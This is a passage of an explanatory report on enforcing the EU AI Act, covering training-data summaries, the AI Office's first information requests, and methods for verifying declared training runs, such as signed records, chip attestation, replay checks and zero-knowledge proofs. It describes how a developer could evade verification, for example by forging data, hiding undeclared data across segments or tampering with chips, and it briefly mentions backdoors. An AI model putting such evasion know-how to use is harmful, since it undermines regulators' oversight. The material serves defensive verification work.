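The share of summaries that are missing has not fallen as more have been published. It was 34 per cent in August (20 of 59) and 37 per cent in December (46 of 126). This may be because the group has looked at more models, and it calls its list of missing summaries preliminary. In August it had found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December it had also found summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance.

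These grades do not measure legal compliance. The assessors score the form's optional fields as if they were mandatory, to reward developers who volunteer more. A developer could therefore answer every compulsory question properly and still lose marks.

### Does signing the code of practice help?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary set of commitments that independent experts drew up to help developers comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

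Signing the code seems to make little difference to what the public can find out. In the December grades from AI Accountability Lab, xAI's Grok 4.5 got a C for both transparency and usefulness, the same as Mistral Large 3. OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries got lower grades for usefulness, although both companies had signed. xAI is only one company, so this is weak evidence.

There is also reason to expect no difference between signatories and non-signatories. A signatory can meet much of the transparency chapter by keeping good documentation for the AI Office, and the public never sees that documentation. The public summary is compulsory whether or not a company signs, and the European Commission treats its own form, rather than the code, as the only guidance for the summary.

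### The first formal requests

The AI Office uses its formal powers when informal discussions with developers are not enough, according to the European Commission. It did so within weeks of the powers taking effect.

Accounts differ on when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in their dealings with the office, gives the date as 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in an interview published on 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said the Commission had used its new powers for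 the first time that week.

The confusion may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen wrote on the weekend of 29 August. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes the post and reports that the Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September.

The requests required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. According to Euractiv, the Commission contacted developers that had not published the training data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. By that account, a company with a published summary could still have received a request. Mondaq describes the group more narrowly, as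 companies that had done neither.

The Commission did not name the recipients, though some were Chinese, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they were among the recipients. The October cash.ch headline *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is about cyberattacks by their models, not missing summaries.

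### What a "simple" request requires

Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. Elsewhere in EU law, including competition cases, a company may decline to answer a simple request and must answer only after the Commission issues a formal decision. According to Mondaq, the AI Act makes the same distinction for some AI systems that the AI Office supervises.

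Developers of general-purpose models, by contrast, have no voluntary option when the European Commission requests information. Under the Act's provision, set out on the Commission's *Article 91* page, they "shall supply" it. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, what it wants and by when, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers can reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

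It is less clear when the Commission can fine a company for ignoring a request for information. Euractiv reports that the Commission would first send a second request, and could fine the company if it ignored that one too. Mondaq reports that ignoring a request can itself lead to a fine. Both can be right if the second request is the Commission's practice rather than a legal requirement. A company that had not published its summary would gain little by staying silent, since the maximum fine is the same for failing to publish as for ignoring a request.

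Answering carries a different risk. If the example developer tells the AI Office that it crawled 10 million domains but publishes a list of 1,000, it gives officials evidence that its summary is incomplete, unless it counts as a small or medium-sized company. The Commission can also ask for the technical file and compare it with the answer and the summary.

The Commission must follow a set procedure before it can fine a company for a poor answer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, an implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 sets out how the Commission must open proceedings, let the company see the file and respond in writing to preliminary findings, and protect confidential information.

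On 11 October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and that the requests alone did not establish any breach. In early December, AI Accountability Lab said the AI Office was still investigating whether developers had complied with the duty to publish summaries.

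## Making signed records of a training run

When the AI Office asks a developer how it trained a model, the training may have ended more than a year earlier. The developer can produce logs, but it has controlled them since then and could have edited them. To rule out such edits, it has to make its records during the run in a form that lets outsiders check later that they have not been changed.

### Hashes and Merkle trees

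A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called its hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always has the same hash, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

A developer that publishes the hash of its dataset before training commits to that dataset. If it later shows an inspector different data, the hashes will not match. A regulator or a public log should hold a copy of the hash from the start, as evidence that it was published before training.

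To check a single hash of the whole dataset, an inspector needs the whole dataset. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets the developer prove that one file belonged to the dataset without handing over the rest. Suppose the dataset has four files: a web crawl, some computer code, licensed news and a set of manuals. The developer builds the tree in three steps:

1. It hashes each file, which gives four hashes, H1 to H4.
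2. It joins H1 to H2 and hashes the pair to get H12, then does the same with H3 and H4 to get H34.
3. It joins H12 to H34 and hashes that pair. The result is the root.

The developer publishes only the root, which is 32 bytes long. Changing one word of the news file would change H3, and therefore H34 and the root.

A year later, the newspaper asks for proof that the developer's dataset contained the version it had licensed. The developer gives an inspector the news file and the hashes H4 and H12. The inspector hashes the file to get H3, joins it to H4 and hashes the pair to get H34, then joins H12 to H34 and hashes again. If the result matches the published root, the news file was in the dataset.

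The inspector never sees the other three files. But if the manuals were easy to guess, someone could hash a guess and compare it with H4. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each file before hashing it.

Doubling the number of files adds only one hash to each proof. For the 5 billion documents in the running example's crawl, a proof needs 33 hashes, or about 1 kilobyte.

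The developer could also attach a source class, such as "licensed", to each file before hashing it. The developer could not then change the label without detection, but the label might have been wrong from the start.

A Merkle tree does not solve the completeness problem. If the developer also trained on a fifth file, containing users' chats, but left it out of the tree, the proofs for the other four files would still work.

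### Bills of materials for AI

An AI bill of materials links the data to a particular model, which a root alone does not do. It lists the hashes of the datasets, code and any base model that went into a training run, together with the hash of the resulting weights. Whoever makes the list signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

The signature is more trustworthy if it comes from someone other than the developer. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform built at Ghent University to which the developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings such as the number of passes over the data. The platform trains the model in an isolated software environment, hashes the input and output files, and records the settings and software versions. It then signs the whole record with its own key.

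AIBoMGen does not let developers run their own code on the platform, because that code might falsify the record. It therefore supports only a few approved kinds of training, for models that sort items into categories or predict numbers from tables and images. A company training a large language model writes much of its own training software, so it could not use the platform in its present form.

Vandendriessche and colleagues tested AIBoMGen on one computer with a consumer graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 3060. Training took 13 to 231 seconds, depending on the number of passes. Making each record took about 0.4 seconds, or 3 per cent of the shortest job and 0.2 per cent of the longest.

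Those jobs were tiny, and hashing takes longer with more data. At four bytes per token, the example developer's 8 trillion tokens take up 32 terabytes. One processor core hashing a gigabyte per second would need about nine hours, which is still short compared with a 35-day run, and many cores could share the work.

Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. They also suggest that each organisation could hold its own signing key in a fuller version. That would weaken the evidence, because a developer with the key could sign a record that the platform never made.

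Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a similar record for language models that would not restrict the training code. It would cover:

- the datasets and how the developer sampled from them
- the training code
- the software environment
- the main settings
- the type of chip
- the start and end times, with hashes of the logs and the finished model

The developer would sign these claims through Sigstore, a public service for signing software. Before anyone released the model or used it for further training, an automatic gate would check the signatures and scan the files for malicious code. The gate would then admit the model, block it, or, if evidence was missing, set it aside for a person to review.

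Nobody has yet measured how well this works or how long it takes. The paper is a four-page position statement with a plan for testing the gate, including its delay at each stage. The proposed record also lacks two of the four numbers in the hardware formula for compute, the number of chips and their utilisation. It would include the running time and the type of chip, which an inspector could use to look up the peak speed. Adding the two missing fields would be easy, but the developer would still fill them in.

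### How a chip signs a record

Hardware attestation replaces the developer's signature with one from the machine that did the work. It usually takes five steps:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a private key into the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the computer starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
3. The verifier sends the chip a new random number, so that the developer cannot pass off an old report as a current one.
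4. The chip signs the measurements and the random number with its private key.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with those of the software it expected.

A correct report shows that a genuine chip loaded a particular program, but someone still has to read that program to find out what it does.

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a working demonstration called AICert. It uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security component found in most servers. The module keeps measurements in registers that software cannot directly overwrite. It adds a measurement by joining it to the register's current value, hashing the pair and storing the result, so the final value depends on all the measurements and their order. AICert records the training data, the procedure and the finished weights this way.

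AICert covers only fine-tuning on Microsoft's Azure cloud with data that is publicly available online. When Aguirre and Millet wrote, no third party had audited it and nobody had tested its robustness. Matching hashes only show which files the developer used, and someone still has to find out who owns the rights to them. Aguirre and Millet therefore go too far when they claim that a verifier could use AICert to confirm that fine-tuning involved no copyrighted data.

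A trusted execution environment goes further by isolating the program while it runs, so that other software on the machine cannot read or change its data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the company EQTY Lab uses such an environment to record training. Keys in the processor and the AI chip sign a list of the software loaded at the start, along with a temporary key. The temporary key signs any data or code loaded later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against these signatures.

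### What today's AI chips can attest

Nvidia's H100, the chip in the running example, already has much of the necessary hardware. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the chip has keys fused in at manufacture, starts only with firmware that has a valid signature, and can produce signed reports about its state. It also has counters for floating-point operations, memory use and power.

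Together, these parts cannot yet produce a signed FLOP total. Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware interface may be able to interfere with them. Ansari considers using these counters the weakest of the proposed ways to meter compute on a chip, and rates on-chip metering in general as needing research and development. He gives the same rating to using trusted execution environments on AI chips to prove facts about training to a regulator.

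Scale is another problem, because a regulator would need one record covering all 8,192 of the example developer's chips. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that Nvidia's early version of confidential computing, its name for this protection, worked only within a single server. Ansari described a similar limit in April 2026 but relied on a 2025 report, which also said that Nvidia planned to extend the feature in its next generation of chips. The limit may therefore be out of date.

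Even a perfect counter would include work that the European Commission excludes, such as recomputing activations. The developer would have to identify that work, and an inspector would need the training code to check the developer's claim.

The chip can attest even less about a data class. It can sign a file's hash, but the file's bytes don't reliably show whether the developer bought the file, crawled it or took it from users. A person has to establish the source first and sign a statement linking the hash to the class. The chip's record can then show that the file went into the run.

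### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most detailed proposal for filling these gaps is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) developed it in work commissioned by ARIA, a British research funding agency. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple explain that hardware was chosen partly because the alternative, zero-knowledge proofs, still requires an extremely large amount of computation for AI.

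The design adds two parts to an AI chip. A small "guarantee processor" monitors the chip and signs records of what it does. A sealed enclosure protects the chip and the processor from physical interference. The designers want the guarantee processor to be open source, so that people who distrust its manufacturer can inspect it.

In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for this processor is the network card, which already handles traffic between servers. The guarantee processor could count operations using the chip's own counters, the instructions sent to the chip or the chip's power use. It could also repeat a random sample of the calculations to check that the chip performed them as claimed.

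Adding up the work of many chips is harder because they constantly exchange results. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends the result back. If each chip kept only a single running total, B's total would be 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 to get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000.

Petrie and Aarne avoid this by giving each chip a log with a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced its data. Whenever a chip sends data, it also sends its whole log. The recipient adds entries for any chips missing from its own log, and where both logs have an entry for the same chip, it keeps the higher number.

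| Event | Chip A's log | Chip B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | Empty |
| A sends its result to B, which performs 1,000 | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result back to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

Chip A already has an entry of 2,000 for itself, so it adds only B's 1,000. Each chip first switches off and on to clear its memory, then sets its count to zero. The finished weights leave the system with a signed copy of the log.

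The logs are small. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 30 megabytes for a million chips, so the example developer's 8,192 chips would need about a quarter of a megabyte. They estimate that describing every calculation would take roughly 10 kilobytes per second for each chip, which would total about 250 terabytes for all the developer's chips over the example's 35 days.

### Work hidden in the input data

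A developer could try to evade the count by doing part of the training elsewhere and bringing in the result as ordinary training data. If a half-trained model were disguised as a dataset, for example, the record would include none of the operations already used to train it.

Petrie and Aarne suggest two defences. An auditor could inspect samples of the incoming data, then certify the data as human-made by signing its hash. Alternatively, the system could accept only data whose hash had been on record for, say, three months. With that wait and a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run, a developer trying to reach 10^27 by restarting from disguised checkpoints would need more than two years.

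Recording the hash of everything that enters the chips would also help an auditor check that the developer's declaration is complete. If a developer declared "no user data" but trained on a folder of chats, the log would contain hashes that matched nothing on the auditor's list. An ordinary Merkle tree cannot reveal this, because the developer chooses what goes into it. However, chips usually receive shuffled batches of tokens rather than whole files, so the auditor would also need a record of which files each batch came from.

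The log and the European rules count synthetic data differently. The log counts work that could have influenced the final model, and Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that it might miss failed attempts whose results a chip never sent on. The Commission includes the compute used to generate synthetic text that is later rejected, and without that compute the example developer's total would not exceed the threshold.

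The log's total could also be too high, because it includes every operation since the chip started, even evaluations that the Commission excludes. A regulator would have to adjust the total before using it.

### When it could be ready

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large data centres by 2027, but their estimates make that look unlikely. They think it would take one to three years to make an enclosure that reveals tampering from existing technology, and two to four years to make a complete system that is added to existing chips, if it were easy to integrate.

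Building the system into new chips would take longer. The report estimates one to four years to change the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace older ones in the most advanced training. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so a manufacturer that had started in April 2025, when the report came out, would finish between late 2028 and early 2033.

Ansari cites another estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Aarne co-wrote both estimates, so their rough agreement is weak support. The flexHEG designers had a prototype that measured power use, but counting operations across thousands of chips is much harder.

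### False statements and broken hardware

Suppose an employee labels 0.3 trillion tokens of users' chats as licensed data, and the developer then hashes the files, signs the list and trains on attested chips. Every hash would match and every signature would be valid, but the declaration would be false. The records would at least stop the developer from changing its account later and give an inspector specific files to request.

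A false record can also carry a genuine signature, if someone obtains a chip's private key and uses it to sign the record. Trusted execution environments usually protect a customer's data from other software or from the company that runs the cloud. A regulator would need them to withstand a developer who has a reason to cheat, and who may own the chips and keep them in its own building for years. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in these environments, some of which depend on physical access to the hardware. Ansari points to the long series of flaws in Intel's SGX, an early version.

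Petrie and Aarne accept much of this. They note that Nvidia did not claim its protection could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. They judge records from such environments probably insecure against a skilled opponent with unlimited access. But they think this level of security may be enough for regulation within one country, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat the system. In a large company, such an effort would probably involve many employees, any of whom could report it.

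The designers rely on the enclosure for stronger protection. If its sensors detected tampering, it would erase the signing key and could permanently disable the chip. Similar enclosures already protect small cryptographic processors. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest American security rating and knew of no public break of any, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. AI chips are harder to enclose because they produce far more heat and need maintenance.

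A cheaper option is to use seals and cameras that reveal tampering without preventing it. Some seals from the Cold War turned out to be breakable, but Petrie and Aarne argue that it would be difficult to break the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing. Ansari also thinks regulators should, like nuclear inspectors, aim for evidence of tampering rather than unbreakable hardware.

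The example shows why this could work. Suppose the developer spread all 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP evenly over its 8,192 chips. To reduce the reported total to 10^25, it would have to hide about 14 per cent of the work, which would mean altering about 1,130 chips even if those chips reported nothing. If tampering always left a visible trace, an inspector who examined 30 chips at random would have only about a 1 per cent chance of missing every altered one.

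That calculation works if every chip reports separately. In the flexHEG design, the chip that exports the finished weights signs the combined log, so a developer who broke into that chip might be able to replace the whole log with a false one. A regulator should therefore collect logs from many chips and compare them.

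## Checking a declared run by replay and proof

A signed record commits a developer to its claims about a training run, but those claims could still be false. An inspector can test them with what researchers call replay, which means repeating part of the run and checking whether it produces the same weights.

Repeating all of the training would be too expensive. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government doing so would have to spend as much on compute as all the developers combined. An inspector therefore repeats a small sample, and can draw it only from runs the developer has declared.

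### Rerunning one segment

Developers routinely save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one moment in training. Suppose the developer in the running example saved 1,000 checkpoints while training its 200-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens. These checkpoints divide the run into 1,000 segments, each covering 8 billion tokens and about 50 minutes of work on 8,192 chips.

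A replay check has four steps:

1. The developer gives the inspector a transcript of the run, containing the checkpoints, the training code, the settings and the data in its training order.
2. The inspector picks a segment at random, say the 412th.
3. The inspector loads checkpoint 411 and trains it on the data listed for segment 412.
4. The inspector compares the resulting weights with checkpoint 412.

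The developer has to publish a hash of the transcript before the second step. Otherwise it could wait for the inspector to choose segments and prepare only those.

Two runs of the same segment rarely give exactly the same weights, so the inspector needs a measure of how close they are. The usual one compares the gap between the two results with the distance the weights moved:

error = 2‖R − E‖ / (‖R − S‖ + ‖E − S‖)

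S is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, E is the recorded checkpoint at the end, R is the result of the rerun, and the double bars mean distance. If the weights moved 10 units in both runs and the two results are 0.5 apart, the error is 0.05. The inspector accepts the segment if the error is below a set limit, but will reject honest developers' work if the limit is too low and accept false transcripts if it is too high.

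### Proof-of-learning and its critics

Jia and colleagues introduced this method in 2021 under the name proof-of-learning. According to Choi and colleagues, it was meant to settle disputes over who owned a model. A thief who copied the finished weights would have no checkpoints, and inventing a convincing set was supposed to take as much computation as the original training. The method therefore only had to defeat cheats who used less computation than that.

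In 2022, other researchers found ways to cheat that took less computation. Zhang and colleagues, and separately Kong and colleagues, showed how to forge training data that would carry a model from one chosen checkpoint to the next, so the rerun would match even though the original run had never used that data. Fang and colleagues exploited the limit on how much the inspector can rerun. If the inspector can rerun only a tiny fraction of the segments, a developer that falsifies a modest number will probably escape detection.

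A developer may also have really trained its model but hidden some of the data or compute it used. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) sketched a broader system for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs. The paper defined the problem of proving a whole training transcript, including the settings, but did not solve it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud then worked on a similar problem they call proof-of-training-data, which is to show exactly which data produced a given set of weights.

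### Fixing the data order in advance

They defend against forged data with a rule for choosing the random seed, the number that determines all the "random" choices in a training run. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes to a 32-bit number it chooses, and hashes the result to get the seed. Public random-number generators then use the seed to set the model's starting weights and shuffle the data. An inspector can repeat the calculation from the hashes alone.

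Changing one letter of one document gives a different seed, and so a completely different data order. An attacker must know the weights at checkpoint 411 to forge data that leads from there to checkpoint 412. But under this rule, the attacker must fix all the data before knowing any weights, including the starting ones.

The 32-bit number lets an honest developer run several experiments on the same data. The rule also allows training in stages, with a new seed for each new dataset, as long as each dataset is large enough that nobody could find a convenient order by trial and error.

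### The memorisation test

Choi and colleagues address the budget problem with a test that uses little enough compute to run on every segment. The test relies on their observation that a language model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, and that this advantage then fades.

The inspector measures how much the model has memorised a document by subtracting its loss on the document from its average loss on text held out of training. If the average is 3.0 and the loss on the document is 2.8, the memorisation score is 0.2. For documents listed in segment 412, the average score should peak at checkpoint 412. A peak somewhere else, or no peak, suggests that the checkpoint did not come from training on that data. Membership inference also tests a model for traces of an item, but usually without access to the checkpoints.

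Testing 1 per cent of the data this way uses about 1.3 per cent of the original training compute, which for the example developer is 11 hours of the whole cluster's time. Rerunning any segments the inspector chooses takes additional compute.

The main experiments used GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. Choi and colleagues trained it on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saved 18 checkpoints, and simulated several kinds of cheating.

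| What the developer does | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Joins two separate runs and reports them as one | The weights jump at the join, and memorisation of earlier data stops abruptly |
| Blends the two runs to smooth out the jump | The blended checkpoints fail the memorisation test |
| Skips some of the declared data | Part of the segment scores like text the model never trained on |
| Adds undeclared data | The weights move further than expected |

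To detect skipped data, the inspector finds the score that 10 per cent of held-out documents fall below. Suppose 4 per cent of the documents in a segment fall below it. Skipped documents should score like held-out ones, so if the developer had skipped more than 40 per cent of the segment, more than 4 per cent of its documents would have scored that low. In the experiments, the test could distinguish an honest segment from one with only 5 per cent missing. But it gives only an upper limit on how much the developer skipped, and the inspector has to rerun the segment to confirm that anything is missing.

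Added data is harder to detect because an inspector cannot calculate scores for documents that nobody has disclosed. The memorisation test showed nothing unusual even when a segment contained 50 per cent more web text than declared. But the extra text made the weights move visibly further during that segment, as did adding just 5 per cent computer code, which is less like the declared data. Rerunning the segment then exposed the difference.

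### What these tests miss

Choi and colleagues say their method cannot detect small amounts of added data, so it cannot yet catch copyright violations. A novel of 130,000 tokens would be about one part in 60,000 of an 8-billion-token segment. The method also cannot detect slight edits made directly to the weights, which someone could use to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. A developer might also hide added data by secretly lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights.

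The defence against forged data does not work for reinforcement learning. The developer cannot hash and shuffle the data in advance because the model has not generated it yet.

It is also uncertain how well the tests work on larger models. The largest model they examined was a 1-billion-parameter version of Pythia, 1/200 the size of the example model. Memorisation became clearer as models grew, which is encouraging, but it seemed weaker near the end of training. They describe their tests as a first proposal and expect other researchers to find new attacks.

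### How many segments to check

If a share p of the segments is false and the inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 1 per cent false and 300 checks, that is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. This assumes that a check always recognises a false segment. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calculates the chances for other numbers of checks:

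| Checks | If 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

The total number of segments does not appear in the formula, but it determines how much computation and storage the checks require. With 1,000 segments, the example developer's inspector would have to repeat 30 per cent of the run to make 300 checks. With 100,000 segments of 80 million tokens, the inspector would repeat only 0.3 per cent, but the developer would have to keep 100,000 checkpoints. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would take up 40 petabytes, and the training software's other records would need more space.

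The 95 per cent chance of detection applies only to cheating on a large scale. Suppose the developer trains on 2 billion tokens of viral genomes and declares them as ordinary web text. If it uses them all in one stretch, they fill 25 of the 100,000 segments. The chance that 300 random checks find at least one of the 25 is about 7 per cent. Raising it to 95 per cent would take nearly 12,000 checks, or 12 per cent of the run. If only one segment is false, which could hold about 600 novels, 300 checks have a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it.

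An inspector can improve these odds by running the tests that need little compute on every segment and then replaying the suspicious segments. An unbroken block of genomes labelled as web text would probably fail the memorisation test, because the model would not have trained on the declared text.

The developer could respond by spreading the genomes thinly over the whole run and not declaring them. Each segment would then contain about 20,000 undeclared tokens among 80 million. Every random check would select a falsely declared segment, but the rerun might match closely enough to pass. The smallest difference the inspector can detect depends on how closely honest reruns agree.

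### Why reruns differ

Computer chips round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000 and round the result, 1,004, to 1,000. Adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If the chip added the two 4s first, the total would be 1,008, which it would round to 1,010.

AI chips keep more digits, but they split each sum among many parallel threads and often add the partial results in whatever order the threads finish, which can change from run to run. The resulting differences in the sums are tiny at first, but each training step starts from the slightly different weights the previous step produced.

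One answer is to tolerate small differences, as proof-of-learning does. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) applies a related idea to the traffic leaving an isolated group of AI servers. The verifier tests how well a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output. The better the prediction, the less room the output has for results from undeclared work. Any tolerance leaves some room, though, and thinly spread genomes might fit within it.

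The alternative is to force the chips to add in a fixed order, so that a rerun matches to the last bit. Spreading the genomes would then be the developer's worst option, since almost any check would expose it. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), measured what this costs by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 chips:

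| Text length (tokens) | Normal step (milliseconds) | Deterministic step (milliseconds) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 | 540.3 | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 | 1,038.0 | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 | 1,222.0 | 8.2% |

Most of the slowdown comes from the attention step, so it grows with the length of the text. The example developer trains on texts of 8,000 tokens, so the same slowdown would add nearly three days to its 35-day run.

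The true figure could be higher, because developers of large models often split each layer's arithmetic across several chips, which then add up their partial results. The two settings that made this addition deterministic reduced communication speed by 64 and 89 per cent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the effect on the whole run to be small in most cases, since chips can calculate while they communicate, but they have not tested this. They propose writing custom software to avoid the slowdown.

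### The burden on the software

The measured slowdown also leaves out the engineering work needed to make a rerun match exactly. Everything has to be deterministic, including the training framework, the mathematical libraries, the communication between chips, the compiler, the developer's own code and the data pipeline. Some of this software is closed, so the developer can't fix it, and any update could make the run nondeterministic again. Honest developers would have to do this work too, which would give them a reason to move to computers that nobody monitors.

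Cankaya is more optimistic and says an inspector could reproduce the rounding even on different hardware. The developer would have to avoid operations whose result depends on which thread finishes first, and record the chip type, the exact weights, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions, and how many texts it processed together. However, the demonstration behind this claim ran a finished model, and training has more parts that can vary.

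Even deterministic software cannot prevent hardware faults. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one undetected error for every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. The example run took about 6.9 million chip-hours, so it would contain roughly 70 to 690 errors. If each error spoiled a different segment, up to 0.7 per cent of the segments in an honest run would fail an exact comparison. At the higher rate, 300 checks would find about two failures.

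Faulty chips can also cause mismatches, so an inspector who treated every mismatch as cheating would accuse honest developers. But if inspectors routinely excuse mismatches, a dishonest developer can blame a faulty chip. Cankaya suggests that both sides agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch and how much more the developer must disclose at each stage. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing faults from cheating as an unsolved problem.

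### Replay without handing over the data

Ordinary replay requires the developer to show an inspector its data, weights and code, which few companies would want to do. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could send only hashes and bring out the real files on a secure cluster during the check. Cankaya describes how such a cluster could work for an agreement between rival governments that don't trust each other's chips:

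1. Devices on the network cables hash all the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers. Only the hashes go to the verifier.
2. The developer stores the traffic, or keeps enough information to recreate it.
3. The verifier picks hashes at random, and the developer feeds the matching records into an isolated set of computers in its own data centre.
4. The developer, the verifier and a third party have each supplied one of these computer systems. All three rerun the work and compare their results.
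5. If the results agree and the work was permitted, the verifier learns only that the chosen records passed.

The chips used for the rerun might themselves be compromised. A small, simple device that the verifier trusts therefore sends them the inputs but not the developer's claimed result, so they can't simply repeat it.

Cankaya's target is a system that existing data centres could install within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware and ideally less than 1 per cent. The paper's worked example and cost calculations cover running finished models. Training is harder to monitor because the chips exchange far more data, so the monitoring devices would have to surround the entire training cluster or keep up with very fast traffic inside it.

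### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer keep its data and weights private without an isolated room of computers. It is a short file that anyone can check to confirm that a calculation is correct, without learning anything else about the numbers involved. To make one, software turns the calculation into a long list of equations, called constraints, and computes a proof that the developer has numbers that satisfy them all.

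Checking a proof can take milliseconds, but making one is slow. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an earlier estimate that making proofs would add about 500,000 times overhead to training. At that rate, the example developer's 35-day run would take about 48,000 years on the same chips.

Cankaya reports that a system called zkLLM takes 803 seconds on an A100 chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At 40 per cent utilisation, the same chip could do the processing itself in about 0.4 seconds. The proof covers only a forward pass, and training also needs a backward pass and an update. Another system, VeriLoRA, takes about 250 seconds to prove a single step of a light form of fine-tuning on a model of similar size.

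These systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chip performed. Zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, so the software first converts the model's decimals into a simpler format. This difference may be acceptable for checking a chatbot's answer, but an inspector of training wants to know which operations the chips carried out, including how they rounded.

### The June 2026 proposal

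Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the cost falls dramatically if the developer proves only a random sample of the work. Their design combines published hashes, observation of the network and random challenges:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a single hash that covers its training procedure, dataset and starting weights. The auditor publishes a hash of a secret random seed.
2. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results from every layer at every step. A device that the auditor controls separately hashes the traffic between servers.
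3. Once these records are complete, the auditor signs them and reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and individual numbers to check.
4. The developer reruns the chosen steps and produces zero-knowledge proofs that the chosen numbers follow from the declared procedure and match the hashes.

The developer does not know the seed during training, so it cannot prepare for the challenges, and the auditor cannot change the seed afterwards. The device on the network makes it harder for the developer to publish a consistent set of hashes for training that never took place.

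Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. The design checks 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each resulting matrix. If 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is 0.99^4,605, or about 10^−20. A well-known shortcut for checking that C is the product of A and B compares A(Br) with Cr for a random column of numbers r, which takes much less work than multiplying A by B again. It fails here because the two calculations add numbers in different orders and so round differently.

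Even with this sampling, proving one complete training step of a model like Llama 3.1 405B would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps of a run would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the assumed training budget of $100 million. The proposal is therefore to prove 10 complete steps and run about 10,600 smaller checks, for a total of about $326,000.

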